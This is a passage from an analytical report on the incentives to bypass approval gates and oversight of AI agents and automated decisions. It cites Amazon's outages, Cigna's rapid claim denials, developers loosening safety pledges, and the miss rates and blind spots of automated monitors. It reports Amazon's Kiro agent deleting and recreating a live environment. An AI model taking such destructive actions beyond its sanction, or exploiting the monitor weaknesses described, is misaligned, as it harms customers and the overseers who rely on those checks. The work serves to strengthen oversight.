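A state audit published in December 2025 examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". Of the auditors' test calls about the law, 75% went to the wrong place. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's account of the audit, reports that the city received two complaints in two years. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's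 auditors found at least 17.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the detection probability. If a quarter of complaints reach the right office, and the office recognises one violation in 17, a violation that draws a complaint has about a 1.5% chance of detection. Assuming the maximum fine for a year, the expected penalty is then about $8,050. If only one violation in 100 draws a complaint, the expected penalty is about $80. These amounts indicate only that the threat was probably small, because the two rates come from different tests and few violations would bring the maximum fine.

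Complying can also expose an employer to lawsuits, because an audit that reveals a large gap between groups gives applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, which can cost more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* calls this an incentive for deliberate ignorance. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 and publishing it adds a 2% chance of a $1 million claim. Complying then costs $30,000 on average, and an employer who compares that with $8,050 will skip the audit. Selective publication would also explain why, in nearly all the posted audits, the less-selected group was chosen at more than 80% of the other group's rate, the usual rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases.

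A larger fine would do little to improve enforcement if employers could still declare themselves outside the law, and it would give them more reason to do so. Similarly, a penalty for removing an approval gate can encourage rubber-stamping. Newer AI statutes carry larger fines, but those also depend on someone establishing who is covered.

A published audit can miss discrimination too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for an example that appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. In each job, the lower selection rate is 60% of the higher one, well below the 80% rule of thumb. But the merged figures show 80 of 200 selected in each group, a ratio of 100%. In the model, merging lowers the catch rate, d.

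The city agency has promised to adopt most of the state auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. If the agency starts to recognise violations it used to miss, recorded violations will probably rise at first, even if more employers are obeying the law.

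## Case reports of bypassed or weakened gates

Most bypasses inside a company never reach a court or a regulator. Outsiders hear about them when employees talk to reporters or leak documents, and the company then usually disputes part of the story. Amazon, the health insurer Cigna and the leading AI developers have all drawn public criticism for weak or missing checks. The useful questions in each case are who saved time, who was harmed, how likely anyone was to notice, and what changed afterwards.

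### Amazon's December outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people, that Amazon's own AI tools had caused outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business (relayed in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*). In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

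Amazon blamed the outage on misconfigured access controls and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The newspaper also linked an earlier outage to another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

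Whether the agent or the permissions were to blame matters a good deal to a company that sells Kiro, but it matters less for the economics of the gate, because on either account one engineer could let an agent change a live system without anyone else checking. The bypass may not have been deliberate, since no report shows that the engineer knew the role was too broad. A penalty can't influence someone who doesn't realise a gate is missing, whereas correcting the role would have restored the gate.

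The engineers avoided waiting for a colleague's approval, and customers in one AWS region in China lost a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours. That harm looks small. The outage was bound to attract attention inside Amazon, which reviews such incidents, but if Kiro's change had worked, probably nobody would have asked who approved it. The public was less likely to find out about the outage. The Stack notes that only about one AWS incident a year gets a full public post-mortem, and this one became widely known through employees about two months later.

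Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack adds that Amazon didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

### The pressure to use AI

Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked how many did. No report shows that this target influenced the engineers in December, and developers could easily meet it without skipping a review. But the pressure to use AI seems to have gone beyond the target. By May 2026, employees were giving agents unnecessary tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called Kirorank, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which cites the Financial Times.

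Amazon had told staff that their position wouldn't count in performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several worried that managers were watching anyway. Employees were therefore responding to a consequence they only suspected. A count of AI use rewards an engineer for running an agent whether or not anybody checks the result, so it can make a bypass more attractive without changing the reward for reviewing.

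Amazon withdrew the leaderboard, which it said some employees had built without official approval, and began measuring how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the company revised its guidelines for software engineers in November to put customer results ahead of the amount of AI they use. That removes some of the reward for careless use, but an engineer judged on results may still see review as a delay.

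### The dispute over senior sign-off

A larger set of failures followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's report on internal documents, gives figures for two of them. On 2 March, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. This is the clearest bypass in any of the Amazon reports, but none of them shows that AI was involved.

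*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where managers were due to discuss them. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

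The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, reportedly announced this in an email (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

Amazon did tighten approvals in another way, if the leaked documents are accurate. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes stricter review for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, and NDTV adds that each change needed two reviewers. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Both accounts can be true, because the two-reviewer rule depends on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether AI helped.

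The reported reset also seems easier to enforce than the sign-off rule that Amazon denies. If only AI-assisted changes needed a senior engineer's approval, an engineer could avoid the wait by not mentioning the AI. Hiding which system a change affects is much harder. The reset assigns reviewers to the systems where H, the harm from a mistake, is largest.

The extra review would be worthwhile even if it prevented few outages. If two reviewers each spend an hour on a change, at $100 an hour, the review costs $200. If each lost order costs Amazon only $1 in profit, because many shoppers come back later, an outage like the one on 5 March costs $6.3 million. The review would then pay for itself if it prevented one such outage in every 31,500 changes. It would have to prevent outages more often than that if we counted delays to useful changes, and less often if we counted losses to shoppers and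 to other businesses that sell through the site.

All of that depends on the reviewers paying attention. In June Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argued that putting a person in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", because people are inconsistent and stop paying attention (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). Treadwell's plan partly allowed for this by including longer-term automated safeguards alongside the reviewers, some rule-based and some run by AI agents.

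### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At Amazon a second approval was missing, whereas Cigna's doctors approved the denials, but apparently without looking at the cases. Many US states require a doctor's judgement before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, so the doctor's sign-off is an approval gate. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes PXDX, a claim-review system that reportedly let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that average, at most one claim in fifty can have received a full minute of attention.

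Cigna responded in 2023 that the system doesn't use AI. It said the software helps to pay doctors faster by checking whether the billing codes for common, low-cost procedures match Cigna's published coverage rules. It also said the review doesn't deny anybody care because it takes place after treatment. That is correct, but a patient who has already had the test may have to pay for it. If matching the codes is enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer could openly let the software decide. Any claim that does need medical judgement needs more than 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time.

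The saving was mostly doctors' time. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and needs five minutes to consider a claim, a proper review costs $12.50, compared with five cents for a 1.2-second review.

An insurer has a second reason to hurry that the engineer in the earlier examples didn't have, because a wrong denial can save it money. Suppose a valid claim is worth $200, one patient in ten appeals and wins, and each appeal costs the insurer $50 to handle. The insurer then keeps an average of $180 per wrong denial and spends $5 on appeals, for a gain of $175. In the model, its borne share of the harm is negative. The gain disappears only when four patients in five appeal. Part of the patient's loss is a transfer to the insurer, like Becker's fines, and so isn't a loss to society. The hours patients spend on appeals are a loss to society, as is any care they avoid later because they expect another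 bill.

Patients had little chance of noticing that a doctor had not read their file. They received a vaguely worded letter that did not show how long the doctor had spent on the decision, and they had to appeal to dispute it. Timing records could reveal the problem, because no one can read a medical file in a second.

Stanford Law School's essay uses the term "accountability elasticity" for how much an institution's capacity to explain and correct its decisions grows as it makes more of them. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor can deny 3,000 claims an hour, compared with 12 at five minutes each. Unless the insurer adds appeals staff to match, each patient's chance of a proper hearing falls. Patients in California sued Cigna over the system in July 2023. A lawsuit adds an expected cost for the insurer to weigh against the savings, but it doesn't show whether Cigna's doctors now read the claims.

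### Developers that revise their own commitments

A company can also remove a gate openly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, used to commit it to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for a model's abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. This argument resembles the two-firm game, in which a firm loses business if it keeps its gates while its rival skips them. Anthropic also argued that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards on its own. It kept those as recommendations for the whole industry and promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

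Critics object that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Its signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

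How much danger one company's pause would remove depends on how its rivals respond. A pause might achieve little or even do harm if rivals would build the same system a few months later with weaker safeguards, but it could achieve more if they are racing mainly because the leader is. In Gan's model of three laboratories, when one slows down on its own, the others also slow down, but by less, which partly supports both views. Nobody has measured how real competitors respond.

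Other developers had already made their commitments depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. With a clause like OpenAI's, people at least know about the exception beforehand, although OpenAI itself judges when the condition is met.

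None of these changes is a breach, because a company that lawfully revises a voluntary policy breaks no rule when it later acts under the new version. A breach means skipping a check that is still in force, often in the hope that nobody will notice. In the model, everyone detects the change, but F is close to zero apart from the damage to the company's reputation. Publishing a revision has some value, because customers, employees and lawmakers can object to it, while they never hear about most rubber stamps. Some revisions are also improvements, since a company that learns a safeguard doesn't work ought to replace it.

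Still, revising a pledge can raise the risk as much as breaking it would. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing is expensive, which is also when the company has the most reason to rewrite it. A promise to keep auditing had the same weakness in the inspection game.

### Which decisions developers reserve for people

Without the pledge, Anthropic's leaders decide case by case whether to go ahead. Pistillo and colleagues ask how long humans at the leading developers will keep making such decisions. They find from public sources that senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members, still set the broad direction of research and make the important go/no-go decisions.

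It is less clear which decisions the companies have promised to leave to humans however capable their agents become. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't specified them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates, including large training runs, deploying a model inside or outside the company, safety pauses, and any weakening of agent oversight. Decisions to weaken oversight deserve special care because whoever makes them can remove other gates. A classification of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI covers choices such as which experiment to run next, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

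Developers can save a lot of time by leaving people out. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a 100-minute session contains 20 minutes of work. Halving the waiting cuts the session to 60 minutes, which is 1.7 times as fast. Removing the other 40 minutes of waiting cuts it to 20 minutes, which is three times as fast again. Each cut in human involvement makes the next one more valuable, so c, the cost of using the gate, matters more as everything else speeds up. Approvals account for only part of the waiting, however, because some of it is for new instructions.

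Automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of all the transcripts. The company designed the review to be selective, so reading such a small share isn't a bypass, and it could be enough if the monitors select the right 50. But Anthropic hasn't tested the human review extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

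A sudden problem could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, they would need nearly two years to clear 5,000 flags, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could work faster in an emergency. Even a prompt review may not stop an agent quickly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

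The developer benefits from faster research, while much of the harm from a badly supervised system could fall on the public. Outsiders would struggle to notice a weaker gate, because companies disclose information about their gates voluntarily and irregularly, and each uses its own measures. Even in the most extensive outside assessment so far, carried out by the evaluator METR at Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was also dropped partway through.

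Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish their list of decisions reserved for people, report any that an agent made anyway, and show how often people override proposals that contain planted flaws. They also want independent examiners to check what companies report. Their employer, Apollo Research, already tests the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain work from that recommendation. Their evidence concerns what companies have made public, so a developer without a published list may still have a strict internal one. The paper gives no evidence that an agent has taken over a decision to release a model.

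### The limits of selected cases

These cases, like Grigorev's account, are poor evidence of how often people skip a gate without trouble. TechTarget reports that only 48% of 1,100 developers surveyed by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning tools, said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. Unchecked changes must therefore be common, and most presumably cause no outage.

Even a complete list of failures would be hard to interpret without knowing how often changes skip approval. Suppose 60% of a company's outages followed an unapproved change. If 60% of all its changes are unapproved, skipping approval makes no visible difference to the risk. If only 5% are, an unapproved change is about 28 times as likely as an approved one to cause an outage. The same problem affects the argument about AI. Amazon says there is no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, and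 an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* says the right comparison is the human error rate. Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to settle this, which are how many changes engineers made with and without AI and how many of each went wrong.

A case report also can't show what the missing gate would have done. A second engineer might have stopped Kiro's change, or might have trusted a colleague and approved it within seconds. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that a second engineer would have stopped the change, although an Amazon engineer responsible for a live system has more to lose than a tester.

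Outcomes after a company tightens its gates are also ambiguous. Amazon began its reset after an unusually bad week, and the weeks after such a week are usually better even if nothing changes. Quiet periods are common when failures are rare. A system that averages one serious outage a year has about a 61% chance of having none in any six months, even if nobody reads the approval requests.

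## Designs that organisations can adopt themselves

An organisation can change most of the quantities in the bypass model without waiting for a court or regulator. It can make reviews cheaper or less frequent, make bypasses easier to detect, change how it pays and punishes people, and charge teams for the harm they cause. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and the strongest result comes from factory inspections in India.

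### Fewer and cheaper reviews

The simplest way to lower the compliance cost is to require approval less often. Suppose an engineer gets 100 requests a day, which carry $500 of average harm in total, and the ten irreversible ones account for $450 of it, or $45 each. An engineer who bears a tenth of the harm stands to lose $4.50 on each of those ten, so a $2 review is worth the engineer's time even without a penalty. If each review feels ten cents more expensive than the last, the tenth feels like $2.90, which is still less than $4.50. The other 90 requests carry about 56 cents of harm each. A gate that leaves them out saves $180 of review time a day and gives up at most $50 of protection.

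The sorting has to be right, because a dangerous action in the exempt group gets no review. Anthropic's auto mode exempts actions that only read or search, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo. Most other actions go to the automated check. Auto mode also ignores any standing rule that would let almost every command through. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, so that benefit is still a prediction.

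When a reviewer approves a plan, one review covers many actions. If a task has 50 steps, reviewing them one by one costs $100 in total, while reading the plan for six minutes costs $8. The engineer has 50 cents at stake in each step, or $25 in total, so reading the plan is worthwhile if it would catch at least 32% of the harmful steps. Users reject many plans, so they seem to read them, but an agent can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. A reviewer who relies on the plan in this way will miss mistakes that arise during execution, so irreversible steps still need their own gate.

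An automated check can reduce the burden of an approval gate to almost nothing. In Anthropic's two-stage check, a fast filter screens each action, erring towards blocking, and a slower model re-examines whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, while the two stages together stopped only 0.4%. But on a set of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

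When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After repeated blocks, the program goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is there. Anthropic has also stopped charging customers on most plans for running the check, which removes a small reason to switch it off. It says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers towards turning off permission checks entirely. The model predicts this response to a lower c, but the example is one customer's experience, reported in a vendor's announcement.

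Outside testing has improved the check. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, showed Anthropic some of the successful ones and withheld others. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The check also improved on the attacks Anthropic had never seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

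### What an automated check leaves to deter

In the $2 review example, the average harm is $5 per request and the engineer bears a tenth of it. Suppose each false alarm from the automated check wastes two minutes of the engineer's time, worth $2.67. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the check costs the engineer about one cent per request.

| Gate | Cost per request | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
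|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $5.00 |
| Human review, catching 13.6% | $2.00 | $0.68 | $4.32 |
| Automated check, catching 89% | $0.01 | $4.45 | $0.55 |
| Automated check, then human review | $2.01 | $4.48 | $0.52 |

The check saves the engineer about 44 cents of personal loss per request, so the engineer leaves it on even without a penalty for turning it off. Adding a human review to every request would be wasteful, since even a perfect reviewer could prevent only the remaining 55 cents of harm. If the check catches 83% of harmful actions, as it did in the set of real harmful actions, 85 cents of harm remain and reviewing every request would still be wasteful.

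The engineer's incentives change when the check blocks something. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, only about one block in 46 is justified, so engineers will learn to expect false alarms. But overriding a block has a 2.2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, which averages about $1,090. Suppose an override saves half an hour, worth $40. An engineer who bears a tenth of the loss would lose $109 on average by overriding, so it is better to respect the block. Overriding is worthwhile only for an engineer who bears less than about 3.7% of the loss. An organisation can deter overrides with a modest penalty, because each override leaves a clear record.

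Adding human review to the check is worth the cost only when far more is at stake. If reviewers catch half of what the check lets through, a $2 review is worthwhile when the possible harm exceeds about $364,000. If they catch only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about $3.6 million. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who bears a tenth of the harm will want to skip that review unless the possible harm is at least ten times the threshold, so penalties still matter at these gates.

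A cheap check may also persuade managers to let agents do much more. If agents take about nine times as many actions, as much harm gets past the check as the original number of actions would cause without it.

### Records, second reviews and planted requests

A record helps detect a bypass only if the person responsible can't quietly delete it. LaPosta suggests logs that let operators add entries but not change old ones, with an outside party holding cryptographic commitments to them. A commitment works like a fingerprint of the log that no longer matches if somebody alters an entry. In the worked example, the organisation finds 1% of removed gates by searching its logs. If half the people it would have caught erased the evidence first, the detection probability would fall to 0.5%, and the penalty would have to double to have the same effect.

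LaPosta reports no experiment on whether such logs change behaviour. The logs also preserve an approval given without review as securely as a careful one, so on their own they may encourage rubber-stamping.

Random second reviews check the approvals themselves, but harmful requests are so rare that a second reviewer will seldom see one. If a colleague re-reviews two of an engineer's 100 approvals each day, and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the colleague will see a harmful one about every 20 years. The colleague may miss it too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, note that earlier laboratory studies had conflicting results on whether a second reader helps people find rare targets.

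Dangerous requests are rare, so careless approval usually goes undetected. Organisations can catch it more often by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests. If one request in 200 is planted, an engineer who approves everything fails a test about every two days. To make careful review the cheapest choice, the expected penalty for rubber-stamping has to reach $1.43 per request, so a penalty of $286 per failed test is enough. If engineers were penalised only when real harm occurred, the penalty would have to be $14,300. Reviewing the planted requests adds about a cent to the cost of each real one.

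Airports have long tested their staff this way, by projecting fictional weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, managers check each screener's results every month, and anyone who falls below a target has to take more training. Judging screeners on a month of results makes it less likely that a careful one is penalised for a single miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that the tests give screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US clinical laboratories face similar tests, in which they must process samples whose results the tester already knows.

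The GAO also found that testing programmes can deteriorate. In 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent no projection results to the national database. Some had turned the projections off for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines, and the screening agency had no process for noticing which airports hadn't reported. The agency issued new procedures in October 2016 after the GAO's criticism.

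In a separate programme, testers carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The agency hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that screeners had often found out about the local tests, since many airports struggled to recruit testers whom nobody would recognise. An organisation that plants requests should therefore let someone outside the team choose and time them.

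Planted tests may also improve the catch rate, because people overlook rare targets even when looking for them. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to search screens of letters for a T, which appeared in 10% of trials. When they added test trials and showed the students afterwards where the target was, the students found more of the real targets with almost no extra false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone didn't explain the benefit.

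The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. A company that plants only fake database deletions may train reviewers to spot database deletions and little else. In one version of the students' task, the tests also raised the share of trials with a target to 25%. One planted request in 200 is a much smaller share, so it might help much less.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

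All these checks depend on someone honestly reporting what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines how to achieve that in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

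Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system. They assigned each one an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

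Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory's pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

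This design has much stronger support than the others in this section, because the researchers assigned the new system at random and measured the harm itself. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency win business despite the rechecks. Without rechecks, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. Assigning auditors to factories at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

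A company could copy much of this at its approval gates. If a team's manager picks the reviewers and judges their performance, the reviewers have a reason to be lenient. A central office could assign reviewers at random, give them enough time, and have someone else recheck a sample of their reviews. Paying for accuracy also avoids the flaw in paying inspectors for each problem they find, since an inspector who correctly reports that everything is in order still gets the bonus.

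The comparison with factories is imperfect because an engineer can measure pollution again, while two experts may disagree about whether a request was safe. The factories also cleaned up because the regulator could punish them, and honest reports that nobody acts on would probably change less. Rechecking 20% of reviews at $2 each would cost 40 cents per request, which makes sense only at gates that protect something valuable.

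### Penalties that start small

Most companies would rather not dismiss a good engineer for one skipped review, so a harsh rule may go unused. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes the principles Elinor Ostrom found in communities that had managed shared resources successfully. One is graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

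Suppose the first detected bypass brings a warning, a second within a year costs $50, and a third costs $500. If each bypass has a 1% chance of detection, an engineer who bypasses 100 requests a day will reach the $500 penalty in about three days. Someone who bypasses one a week will go about two years between detections and will usually get only a warning. The scheme therefore penalises frequent bypassing much more heavily than occasional lapses. The warning also shows people that somebody is checking and, unlike the day-care fine, doesn't suggest that it is the worst that can happen. It may also make people more willing to admit mistakes, which is the purpose of discounts for self-reporting.

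When penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, an occasional bypass brings almost no penalty, even if it could destroy a database. Ostrom's principle addresses this because a serious first offence can bring a serious penalty. LaPosta's scale runs from warnings to removal of the AI system, but he also advises removing it after any bypass, which skips the earlier steps.

Research on shared resources generally supports Ostrom's approach. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported as a set, although this finding isn't specific to graduated sanctions. *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (Van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) gives more direct evidence from a laboratory game, in which graduated sanctions worked better than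 strict ones in the long term. It also found partial support for letting participants choose the type of sanction. Engineers who help decide which actions need approval might accept penalties more readily, but the game didn't involve approval gates.

### Charging teams for failures

Companies can also change the incentives around review. Mitchell and colleagues propose replacing productivity targets that discourage careful review, such as those for output volume, with rewards for good oversight. They would also bar people from reviewing requests whose approval would benefit them. In the model, these changes reduce the gain from skipping a review and increase the gain from reading the request.

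A company could go further and charge a team's budget for the failures its agents cause, as well as crediting it for speed. This raises each engineer's borne share, but by less when more people share the budget. If ten engineers share it equally, charging it for the full $50,000 of harm leaves each bearing only 10%, well short of the 40% at which the engineer in the worked example needs no penalty. The charge then works only if the engineers monitor one another, or if a manager who answers for the whole budget monitors them.

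Luck also affects the result. An engineer who approves 100 requests a day unread will let through a harmful one only about once every 100 working days, so a small team could approve requests unread for months without a charge. The company could instead base the charge on the share of planted requests the team misses. If the average harm is $5 per request, a team that missed 86% of them would pay about $4.30 for each real request it handled, and a team that missed 10% would pay 50 cents. The difference of $3.80 is more than the $2 cost of a careful review.

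Charges can also ration a shared reviewer's time. In the earlier example with four teams, one team's extra 50 requests a day cost the other three $150 in missed errors. A charge of $3 per extra request would make that team pay for the attention it took from the others.

The case for these designs comes from the model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend better incentives but report no trial of them, and Amazon revised its targets too recently for results to be available. A team charged for its failures has a reason to hide them or blame another team, so the company needs reliable records before it starts charging.

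### The case for deliberate friction

Mitchell and colleagues think that making oversight easier can ruin it. They start from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. In the model, lowering the compliance cost today lowers the catch rate later. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

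Some designs deliberately add work. An organisation might require reviewers to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or to explain which assumption their approval depends on. It could also have people regularly do the task without AI.

Added work also makes bypassing more attractive, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The type of friction matters too. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before they answered didn't stop them from missing rare targets. Disabling the "approve" button during a countdown may therefore delay users without making them think.

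Another objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one action in a plan that is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but not impossible. Much of their evidence for declining skills comes from other uses of automation, such as writing essays with AI, and from users' own accounts.

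Practice is worth its cost only at gates where requests could cause enough harm. Suppose a reviewer who works unassisted for an hour each week, at a cost of $80, catches 50% of what the automated check misses instead of 5%. If the reviewer sees 50 requests a week and each could cause $50,000 of harm, the practice prevents about $12 of harm a week and isn't worth the time. If each could cause $5 million, it prevents about $1,240 a week.

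In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it. Their remedies include automated checks and limits on which actions require approval, so they are less opposed to risk-based gates than their title might suggest. They do oppose making the remaining human reviews as quick as possible.

### Checks with the same blind spots

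Like Catalini and colleagues, Pistillo and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. In auto mode, for example, one Claude model checks another, and both might mistake a live database for a test copy.

Anthropic partly addresses this by hiding the agent's explanations from the model that checks its actions. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. In tests, the checking model did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions. But hiding the explanations doesn't help if both models lack the same knowledge.

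In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. A human-held key addresses that problem because a person has to approve the specific action.

The 52 dangerous actions from real sessions offer some evidence about shared blind spots. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers, but the set is too small to establish a difference. Anthropic collected only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. A mistake that the agent, the check and the employee all overlooked wouldn't be in the set, so the true miss rate could be higher.

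Even so, the check would have to miss more than 86% of harmful actions to do worse than the testers did. The greater concern is that the same automated check could miss the same kind of dangerous command at every company that uses it. When a tired engineer misses one, an engineer at another company may still catch a similar command. Organisations can reduce this risk by using a second model from a different developer, or by keeping human-held keys for the most harmful actions. Either safeguard helps only if it catches what the first check misses, which an organisation can measure by planting harmful requests that the first check is known to let through.

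## Liability, insurance and statutory penalties

A company whose failures mostly hurt other people has little reason to pay for central reviewers, planted requests or better logs. Courts can change that by making it compensate the victims, and legislatures can set fines for skipping a required check.

### How liability raises the borne share

Suppose a company's AI agents move money for its clients. Without approval gates, there is a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs the clients $100 million. Proper review would prevent the failure and costs $300,000 a year. The gates are worth having because they prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year. But if the company owes its clients no compensation, it saves $300,000 a year by dropping the gates. If it had to compensate them in full, the share of the harm it bears, s, would rise from 0 to 1. Dropping the gates would then lose it $700,000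 a year on average, even if a rival had dropped its own.

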